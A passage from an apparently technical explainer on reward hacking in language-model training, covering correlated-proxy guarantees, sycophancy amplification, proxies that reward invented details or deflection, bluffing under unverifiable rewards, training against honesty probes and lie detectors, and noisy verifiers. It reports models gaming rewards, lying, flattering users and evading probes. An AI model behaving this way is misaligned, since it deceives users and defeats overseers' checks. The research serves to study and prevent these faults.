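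The theory also predicts that the gold score levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues observed it fall. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold score given the comparisons, so a response that the data don't cover gets an average score and the policy never shifts toward it. Real reward models can give such responses high scores, which ensembles and pessimistic scoring are meant to correct.

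### A guarantee from correlation

Many labs know the correlation between their proxy and the gold standard, and would like to know how much optimization it can support. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from it. They count a policy as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves its gold score below that of the starting policy. If the proxy has a correlation r > 0 with the gold standard on the starting policy's outputs, then any policy that writes only outputs the starting policy could also write satisfies

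gold gain/σ_Y ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain/σ_S − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The standard deviations σ_Y and σ_S also refer to the starting policy's outputs. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved:

χ² = average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the trained policy's outputs, minus 1

With both scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the proof splits the proxy score S into rY, which tracks the gold score Y, and a leftover, S − rY. Under the starting policy, the leftover has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its starting standard deviation times √χ². The leftover can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the gold score.

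This is why the guarantee uses chi-squared instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability, while KL divergence averages only the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalizes making rare outputs common much more heavily. The policy in the heavy-tail example raised the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to 1%. Its KL divergence is about 0.15, which looks harmless, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

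The guarantee is conservative. The table shows it for best-of-n selection with r = 0.9 and normally distributed scores, where χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Outputs drawn | χ² | Guaranteed gold gain | Actual gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 31.3 | none | 2.11 |

With r = 0.71, as in the example that opened this section, the guarantee has disappeared by n = 16, although the actual gain there is 1.25. The guarantee has to hold for every relationship between error and quality with the same correlation, including the harmful ones. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some cases the guarantee never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that is better by both scores.

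To use the result in training, a lab subtracts λ√χ² from the average proxy score, with λ = σ_S · √(1 − r²). The lab needs r and σ_S for the starting policy, and an estimate of χ² during training. A proxy with r = 0.9 requires a λ of 0.44 σ_S, and one with r = 0.99 requires 0.14 σ_S. Random noise in the gold labels lowers the measured r, which makes the penalty larger than necessary.

Measuring r is hard because the theorem refers to all outputs the starting policy could write. Suppose r is 0.9 on ordinary outputs, but one output in 10,000 has an additional error of 100 standard deviations. These rare errors double the variance of the proxy and reduce the true correlation to about 0.64. A validation sample of 500 outputs would miss them 95% of the time, and the lab would then set λ too low.

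A low average error doesn't ensure a high correlation either. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the gold score. In the example at the end of the previous section, where the proxy overscored one worthless output in a thousand, the mean squared error was 0.001. But the gold score's variance was smaller, about 0.0008, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the correlation was −1.

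Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, with a large reward model as the gold standard and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy had a gold score of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94 and with the best KL penalty to 16.81. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The team also chose the best penalty weights using the gold score, so the experiment doesn't show how well a lab would do with a weight calculated from r.

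For a model that takes many steps, the penalty must also cover the situations its actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, and slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing only changes in dose choice, with either divergence, produced a policy no better than the starting one. When the penalty also covered the glucose levels patients reached, the resulting policy was almost as good as one trained on the true reward.

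## What models learn from a proxy's systematic errors

Random errors inflate a proxy score without favoring any particular kind of answer, while systematic errors depend on an answer's content. If an honesty score is consistently too high for confident phrasing or long lists of sources, the policy can learn to produce more of them. But training makes a flaw more common when the proxy scores flawed answers above the alternatives, and a proxy can overrate flawed answers considerably without ranking them higher.

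### Undetected and rewarded errors

Suppose a lab compares answers that contain a flaw with answers to the same prompts that don't. Because S = Y + e, the gap in proxy score between the two groups is the gap in gold score plus the gap in proxy error. The table gives invented numbers for three flaws.

| Flaw | Gap in gold score | Gap in proxy error | Gap in proxy score | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
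| Contradicting itself | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Becomes rarer |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | Stays about as common |
| Inventing a detail | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 | Becomes more common |

The proxy overrates answers with any of the three flaws, but training responds only to the difference in proxy score between a flawed answer and a sound one. An answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets the same score as one that corrects it, so training favors neither. Answers with invented details score higher than honest ones, so training favors invention. A lab that looked only at the proxy's error would worry about agreement almost as much as invention.

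The size of the effect follows from the KL-penalized objective described earlier, under which each output's probability is its starting probability times exp(S/β), rescaled. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out how the rate of any behavior changes. In terms of odds, their result is

odds after = odds before × (average of exp(S/β) over flawed answers) / (average of exp(S/β) over the others)

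When optimization is weak, meaning that β is large, only the average scores matter:

change in rate ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean score with the flaw − mean score without it) / β

Here p is the starting rate. If 20% of answers contain invented details and the gap is 0.3, then β = 1 raises the rate to about 25%. With β = 0.1 the approximation fails, and the exact formula gives 83% if all the answers within each group have the same score. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a flaw the starting policy almost never produces becomes more common only slowly at first. A flaw the proxy doesn't detect can also spread if it tends to appear alongside something the proxy rewards, because the average scores reflect everything in the answers.

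Comparing average scores can miss that strong optimization makes a lower-scoring kind of answer more common. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 1. Agreement has the lower average, and with β = 1 it becomes rarer. With the stronger optimization of β = 0.1, the few high-scoring answers dominate the average of exp(S/β), and the odds of agreement rise about 80-fold.

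Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's answer. For each question, they instructed a model to generate 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, which they then scored with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the formula predicts. The share of prompts that favor agreement might differ for responses generated without instructions to agree or correct.

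### Equal accuracy, opposite faults

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared what policies learn from two proxies that are equally accurate but make different errors. They built the proxies on two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and trained both on preference pairs from the same pool. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so they gave it 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy 20,000. Both then ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold standard was the average score from two larger reward models, which stood in for human judgments.

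They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, for a 2×2 grid of four combinations with three runs each. Every run lasted 600 steps and used a KL penalty. Their main measure is the share of the proxy gain that the gold score doesn't support:

unsupported share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are in standard deviations of the scores before reinforcement learning. If the proxy score rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, the unsupported share is 0.4. A share of 1 means the gold score didn't change, and a share above 1 means it fell. Wang and colleagues call this share the capture index because they compare the policy to a firm that profits from its regulator's blind spots.

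After training, the unsupported share was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score leveled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the gold score did fall slightly after its peak in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

Random error would account for part of this. In the normal model from the previous section, with both scores in standard deviations, the gold gain is r times the proxy gain. These proxies correlate at about 0.71 with the gold standard, so the model predicts that roughly 0.29 of the proxy gain is unsupported. Best-of-n selection came close to this, with unsupported shares of 0.24 to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4. The trained policies moved much further from their starting points and ended with shares well above 0.29.

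The unsupported share doesn't show what the policies learned, so Wang and colleagues also tested them on two sets of 300 questions. One set was about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and an honest model would say it couldn't verify them. The other set had ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Unsupported share | Invented details | Factual questions unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
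|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of the tests. Those trained on the Llama proxy left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The kind of fault depended on the proxy, although the unsupported share depended mostly on the policy. A lab could not have predicted which fault to expect from either the matched accuracy or the unsupported share.

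The starting policies already invented details most of the time, and training on the Qwen proxy made them do so nearly always. The Llama proxy caused the larger change. A lab that tested honesty only with questions about nonexistent things would have concluded that the Llama proxy worked well, because invention fell to 17% and 30%. It would have missed that these policies had also stopped answering questions they could answer.

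Score gaps explain most of this pattern. Before training, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty on the two policies' answers, while the gold standard scored them about one standard deviation lower. The Llama proxy scored invention and honest uncertainty about equally on the Qwen policy's answers. On the Llama policy's answers, it scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher, yet training on it reduced invention from 95% to 30%. That gap is a rough estimate because at most about 15 of the policy's 300 answers avoided inventing details. It also compares invention only with admitting uncertainty, and the policy may have learned to deflect because deflection scored higher than either.

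The proxies in this experiment did not detect sycophancy. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion got nearly the same proxy score as those that didn't (a difference of −0.21 to +0.18), although their gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. When policies committed to an answer, a user's suggestion swayed them about as much after training as before, with the effect changing by at most 9 percentage points. The Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy committed to so few answers that its result is nearly uninformative. Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would have grown under a proxy that rewards agreement. Many of the reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues reward agreement on some prompts.

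### Formatting, length and pretraining

Invention and deflection show up in targeted tests, but other features the proxy rewards are visible in everyday answers. To find them, Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from an answer, left the rest unchanged, and scored it again. If removing headings and lists lowers the proxy score much more than the gold score, formatting accounts for part of the proxy error.

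For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in proxy error. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of external resources for about 5%. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, depending on the combination of policy and proxy, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. The Qwen policy trained on the Llama proxy went from 218 to 847 tokens per answer. Together, length and removable features such as formatting explain up to half of the growth in error.

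Formatting also increased in larger models from other developers. In three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its frequency rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during DPO, then stayed flat in the last stage of training, which used verifiers instead of preferences.

Differences in pretraining may explain why two proxies trained on the same kind of preference data reward different things. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same source and quantity of data, and found that each kept biases they could trace to its pretrained model. Wang and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of data quantity, because one proxy needed almost seven times as much data as the other to reach the same accuracy. It also used only one trained copy of each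 proxy, so another Qwen proxy might reward something else.

A proxy was no easier to exploit when it came from the same model family as the model writing the answers. Proxies did score answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high relative to answers from other families, but this bias was present before optimization and didn't clearly grow. The amount of training data made a much larger difference. In best-of-64 selection, the average unsupported share fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

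These findings come from a single preprint whose policies and proxies have only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Judges from two other model families agreed with the two gold reward models on 85% to 87% of the pairs the judges decided, so the findings are less likely to be due to a quirk of the gold models. But people might rate a deflecting answer differently than any of these models do.

### Gold checks during training

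If a lab can afford some gold labels during training, it can use them to penalize answers that the proxy overrates. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy. When they checked an answer, they replaced its proxy score with its gold score and subtracted a fine:

reward if checked = Y − F · max(0, e − τ)

The tolerance τ keeps ordinary errors from being fined, and an answer that exceeds it is fined F times the excess. If an answer exceeds the tolerance by 0.4, the fine is 20 points when F = 50 and 2 points when F = 5. If the lab checks 2% of answers in the first case and 20% in the second, the expected fine is 0.4 points in both. Under an economic model of deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker, the two policies should work equally well.

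The table gives the share of prompts on which LLM judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. The gold score would be a biased measure here because the checks had made it part of the training signal.

| Method | Share of answers checked | Severity of fine (F) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
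| Frequent, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Checks without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted checks | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the share of answers checked (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the rise came between 2% and 5%, and increasing the share from 5% to 20% added only half a point. The result is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding very rare, severe fines than for checking as often as possible.

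Very large penalties probably do worse because they make training erratic. The most negative advantage in training was −28.7 when Wang and colleagues checked 2% of answers and −7.5 when they checked 20%, so a few heavily penalized answers dominated individual updates. The penalties do seem to matter, since checking 5% of answers without them raised the win rate by only 1.4 points. That comparison is rough because each method had only three runs.

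Targeted checks covered answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They had the highest win rate of any partial method, but as the policy changed, the threshold selected 8.2% of answers instead of the 5% Wang and colleagues had planned. Random selection worked just as well per check. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which weakly suggests that the policy had adapted to the rule, but the difference from random checks wasn't statistically clear.

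Two common fixes did worse than training without checks. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and rewarding the lower of the two proxies' scores lowered it to 61.4%. Using the lower score helps only when one of the proxies catches the flaw, and with this fix the policy's answers grew to 728 tokens. The published tests for invented details cover only the policies trained without checks, so they don't show whether gold checks make invented details less common.

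### Paying for a claim that nobody checked

Some rewards favor dishonesty because an honest answer is easier to test than a dishonest one. In Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), *Honesty Is a Race*, a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" earns a flat payment b. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. If p is the model's chance of finding a failing input, an honest attempt earns more on average when

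pr/b > 1

With p = 0.7 and r = 1, for example, the reward for "correct" has to stay below 0.7. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on logic puzzles, two code models, and math problems where "I don't know" earned the flat reward. All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. When p was measured before training, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always choosing the flat reward. In the math task, a model that makes that choice gives up on answering, much like the policies trained on the Llama proxy.

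Some runs slightly below the threshold ended mostly honest because the model got better at finding evidence. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the runs but rewarded honest attempts at random, keeping the average reward the same as at the start. All four ended in bluffing, because finding better evidence no longer increased the reward.

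Raising the reward for "buggy" also taught the two code models to call programs buggy whether or not they were. At a ratio of 3, the models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

In one of the logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still recover the truth from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff. If a model's activations contain this information even when its answers don't, a detector that uses the activations might provide a better honesty reward than any reward based on the text alone.

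### Honesty detectors as rewards

The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues supports a limited version of this idea. The researchers used probes to reward only Gemma's repairs of doubtful claims, never its first drafts, so the 10% drop in hallucinations in those drafts was a side effect of learning to repair them. They also multiplied each probe score by ratings of whether the repair was legible and on topic.

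Inserting repairs into unfinished answers produced most of the 58% reduction in hallucinations with the probes running. Greater accuracy in the rest of the answer after a repair accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points, and the repairs themselves accounted for 13. Untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, achieved about the same reduction as the trained model without insertion (31%). The probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemini judged that Gemma mishandled 42% of those.

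*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested probes as the only alignment signal, apart from a KL penalty that limited other changes to the model. In the harmfulness experiments, models trained against a fixed probe satisfied it almost completely but still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probe to the model after every update, compliance with these requests fell substantially.

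Prasad and colleagues also kept their probes fixed but got a better result, probably because their probes read a frozen copy of Gemma. In the other study, the probe read the activations of the model being trained, and the update adjusted those activations directly.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B for honesty against refitted probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to between 0.70 and 0.75 with sets of probes. General abilities barely changed. The honesty gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the checkpoint that scored highest on the same 100 prompts. That sample is also too small to rank the types of probe with confidence.

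A probe that detects something bad doesn't specify what a good answer is. After training against harmfulness probes, models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for bomb-making instructions, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas called "bomb dish". Other answers were garbled text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect. The answers it improved typically challenged a false premise or disclosed something the original model had concealed.

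### Lie detectors in preference labeling

A lab can also use a detector to help label the preference data that a policy learns from. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated raters who prefer a lie unless a detector flags it. An unflagged lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1, so the proxy rewarded every lie that the detector missed.

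If the detector catches a share t of lies and the policy can't tell which ones, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Policies trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their responses when the detector caught less than roughly 70% of the lies in the labeled data, even though a calculation of expected reward favors telling the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. The calculation fails because it averages over lies already in the dataset, while training shifts the policy toward whichever lies score best. A detector's average accuracy on existing lies can therefore greatly overstate how well it discourages new ones.

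More sensitive detectors generally led to honest policies. Accepting false alarms on about 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the detection rate from about 68% to 91%. With the less sensitive of these two detectors, the policy stayed mostly honest under a strong KL penalty but became mostly deceptive under a weak one. The penalty made much less difference with the more sensitive detector. A strong penalty helps because it keeps the policy close to its starting model, which in this case was already fairly honest.

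DPO was less risky than GRPO, and its deception rates stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. This is probably because DPO doesn't try out new responses during training. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate detector that isn't used for labeling. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on one dataset, in which a lie was any response that contradicted information in the prompt. They don't know whether the same settings would work for much larger models.

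Labs also use probes to monitor finished models, and critics worry that training against a probe will make it useless for monitoring. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. The researchers fitted these new probes on the same labeled examples as the probes used in training, and leave open whether the result would hold under stronger optimization. In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Nanda (2026) defends research on the method but says he doesn't know whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm.

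## Random errors in pass-or-fail checks

If a math checker rejects one correct answer in ten at random, a policy can't learn a style or trick that avoids the mistake. Such errors still shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, and training depends on that difference.

### The verifier as a noisy channel

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier as a channel. The true reward Y goes in, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the observed reward S comes out, sometimes flipped. Two rates describe the channel:

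- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the chance that it fails a correct answer.

A wrong answer therefore earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

average of S given Y = (1 − FPR − FNR) · Y + FPR

The factor in parentheses is Youden's index J. If FPR is 0.2 and FNR is 0.3, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.5 instead of 1.

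The verifier's false positive rate (FPR) adds the same amount to the expected reward of every answer, so it cancels out of the average policy-gradient update. That update equals J times the update from a perfect verifier, where J is the true positive rate minus the FPR. Noise weakens the signal, and reverses it only if J is negative, meaning the verifier passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

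This derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Real verifiers often violate this assumption. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based math checker were correct. Such checkers can reject a correct answer because of its format. Cai and colleagues also cite LLM judges that passed 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step", a phrase a policy could easily learn to write.

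### Does noise change the outcome or only the speed?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how a model learns from a noisy verifier under GRPO. They track p, the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. The derivation has three steps:

1. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.
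2. This gap lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). The rate is small when nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, because there is little to compare.
3. Converting the change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

The result is the learning equation

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ = √(q(1 − q)), and q = 1 − FNR − J · p is the verifier's pass rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

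- If J > 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear.
- If J = 0, the model drifts without any systematic change.
- If J < 0, wrong answers take over.

When J is positive, noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At a given p, the model learns at the speed it would with a perfect verifier, multiplied by the correlation between the observed and true rewards. For example, if the model is right half the time and both error rates are 25%, the correlation is 0.5 and the model learns half as fast.

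Training with a noisy verifier reaches the same final accuracy as training with an error-free one only under certain conditions. A model that never solves a problem has no correct answers to reinforce, however long it trains. With a KL penalty, accuracy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the starting policy. A noisier verifier weakens that push, so the model stays closer to its starting policy and its final accuracy is also lower.

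Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, without a KL penalty. They checked each program with a full test suite, then flipped the verdict at random with fixed probabilities. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were as follows:

| J | FPR | FNR | Validation problems solved |
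|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the equation suggests for such a weak reversed signal. Rad and colleagues think truncation may have contributed. As a model gets worse, it may write answers that exceed the length limit and automatically score zero, which adds false negatives.

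The two rows with J = 0.3 show that the type of error also matters. The equation predicts that false negatives do less harm than false positives early in training, when most answers are wrong. With 87% wrong answers, the predicted speed is 52% of the noiseless speed if all the errors are false negatives, but 23% if they are all false positives. The equation assumes large groups, so the difference should be smaller with the groups of eight used here. Late in training, false negatives do more harm. Without them, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as 1/t. Rad and colleagues cite these late rates in support of their result, although the rates support the opposite conclusion.

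Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerates random noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and redrew the errors throughout training. Average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of noiseless training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They don't claim a general safe threshold, and the confidence intervals include larger losses.

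### Correcting the reward

A lab that knows both error rates can undo the distortion on average. Cai and colleagues call the direct method the backward correction, which inverts the channel formula:

corrected reward = (S − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With the earlier rates of 0.2 and 0.3, a pass becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. The averages return to their true values:

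- correct answer: 0.7 · 1.6 + 0.3 · (−0.4) = 1
- wrong answer: 0.2 · 1.6 + 0.8 · (−0.4) = 0

Individual rewards can still be wrong, and the mistakes are now larger. A wrong answer that passes earns 1.6 instead of 1. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², so the variance of a correct answer's reward rises from 0.21 to 0.84. With J = 0.1, the variance would increase a hundredfold, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates would have large effects.

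The correction also can't recover information that the verifier lost, because it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the gap between correct and wrong answers. The uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so in theory the correction mainly helps by restoring the update's size, including its strength relative to the KL penalty.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage in the policy update with a weight, which is FNR for a pass and FNR − 1 for a fail. With FNR = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, and their averages are:

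- correct answer: 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · (−0.7) = 0
- wrong answer: 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · (−0.7) = −0.5

On average, the update pushes wrong answers down by J and does not directly push correct answers up or down. Correct answers still become more likely because the probabilities must sum to 1. The average update is again J times the true one, and a lab can compensate by adjusting the learning rate.

The forward weight is S minus the constant 1 − FNR. Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, so even the false-negative rate isn't needed to get the update's direction right. The constant can still matter in practice because training uses small batches and clips large updates.

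Ordinary GRPO cancels both corrections if a lab applies them before group normalization. Suppose four of eight answers pass. The raw rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. After the backward correction, the rewards are 1.6 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The same happens with any correction of the form aS + b with a > 0, because subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a.

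Cai and colleagues therefore skip the usual group normalization. For the backward correction, they subtract the average of the other answers' corrected rewards and divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. For the forward correction, they use the weights without subtracting the group's mean. Skipping the normalization also affects more than how noise is handled. If all eight answers fail, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

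*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its correction gives an unbiased gradient in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In GRPO, the correction is approximate because the method divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

### Results on mathematics problems

When Cai and colleagues randomly flipped the rewards of small models training on math problems, both corrections brought performance close to that of training without noise. They also found that overestimating the error rates made the backward correction worse, because its denominator became too small. The forward correction was much less sensitive to such overestimates.

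A real verifier's error rates are unknown and can change as the model changes. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based answer checker and estimated its false-negative rate during training. At each step, they sent a random 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small LLM verifier, in what they call an appeal. Dividing the number of answers that TinyV accepted by 0.1 gives F, the estimated number of false negatives. With P as the number of answers that passed the original checker,

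estimated FNR = F / (F + P)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers pass. The lab sends 60 of the 600 rejections to TinyV, which accepts 15. Scaling that up to all 600 rejections gives F = 150, so the estimated rate is 150/(400 + 150), or about 27%. To smooth out fluctuations, the lab keeps a running average that gives each new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average a weight of 90%.

The estimate assumes that the original checker never passes a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. If five of the 15 answers TinyV accepted were wrong, the true rate would be 100/500, or 20%.

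The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with one attempt per problem. In the "appeals" column, answers that TinyV accepted on appeal earned a reward, with no further correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | TinyV as judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
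| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. With eight attempts per problem, it did slightly worse than the checker for two of the four models. Appeals without the correction lowered single-attempt accuracy for three models, and using TinyV as the only judge lowered it for all four. TinyV may therefore have accepted many wrong answers, which would also make the estimated false-negative rate too high.

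It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from correcting the noise. The comparisons don't include uncorrected rewards without group normalization, so the other changes to GRPO could account for part of it. The same doubt applies to another experiment, in which Cai and colleagues set FPR at 0.2 and made FNR depend on the answer's format, at 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. J was positive for every format, yet uncorrected training reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%, although a correction with one constant rate can't remove errors that depend on format.

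### Errors that repeat

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that claims of robustness to noise rest on experiments with unrealistic noise. Some experiments flipped rewards at random, whereas most practical verifiers follow fixed rules. Others used labels that were meant to be wrong but included some correct ones.

Random errors average out over repeated attempts, but errors concentrated on particular tasks do not. Suppose two verifiers both have an average false-positive rate of 10% and no false negatives. The first passes any wrong answer with a 10% chance, so J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.9 on every task. The second is perfect on 90 of 100 tasks but passes every answer on the other 10. Its average J is also 0.9, but J is zero on those 10 tasks, so the model can't learn them from the reward. A correction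 based on the average rate doesn't help, because right and wrong answers to those tasks still get the same reward.

In controlled experiments with systematic errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that training could slow down, stall or collapse depending on the pattern of errors. Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted which would happen.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used test suite. MBPP has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass, and they pass every time. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Everything else was the same.

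For the main comparison, Zhang preregistered the analysis and a maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points. On 292 held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests solved 0.20 points more than the model trained without them. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the average difference was 0.75 points, which is within the margin. But both models had improved by only about 2 points over their starting point, so a 0.75-point loss would be more than a third of the improvement.

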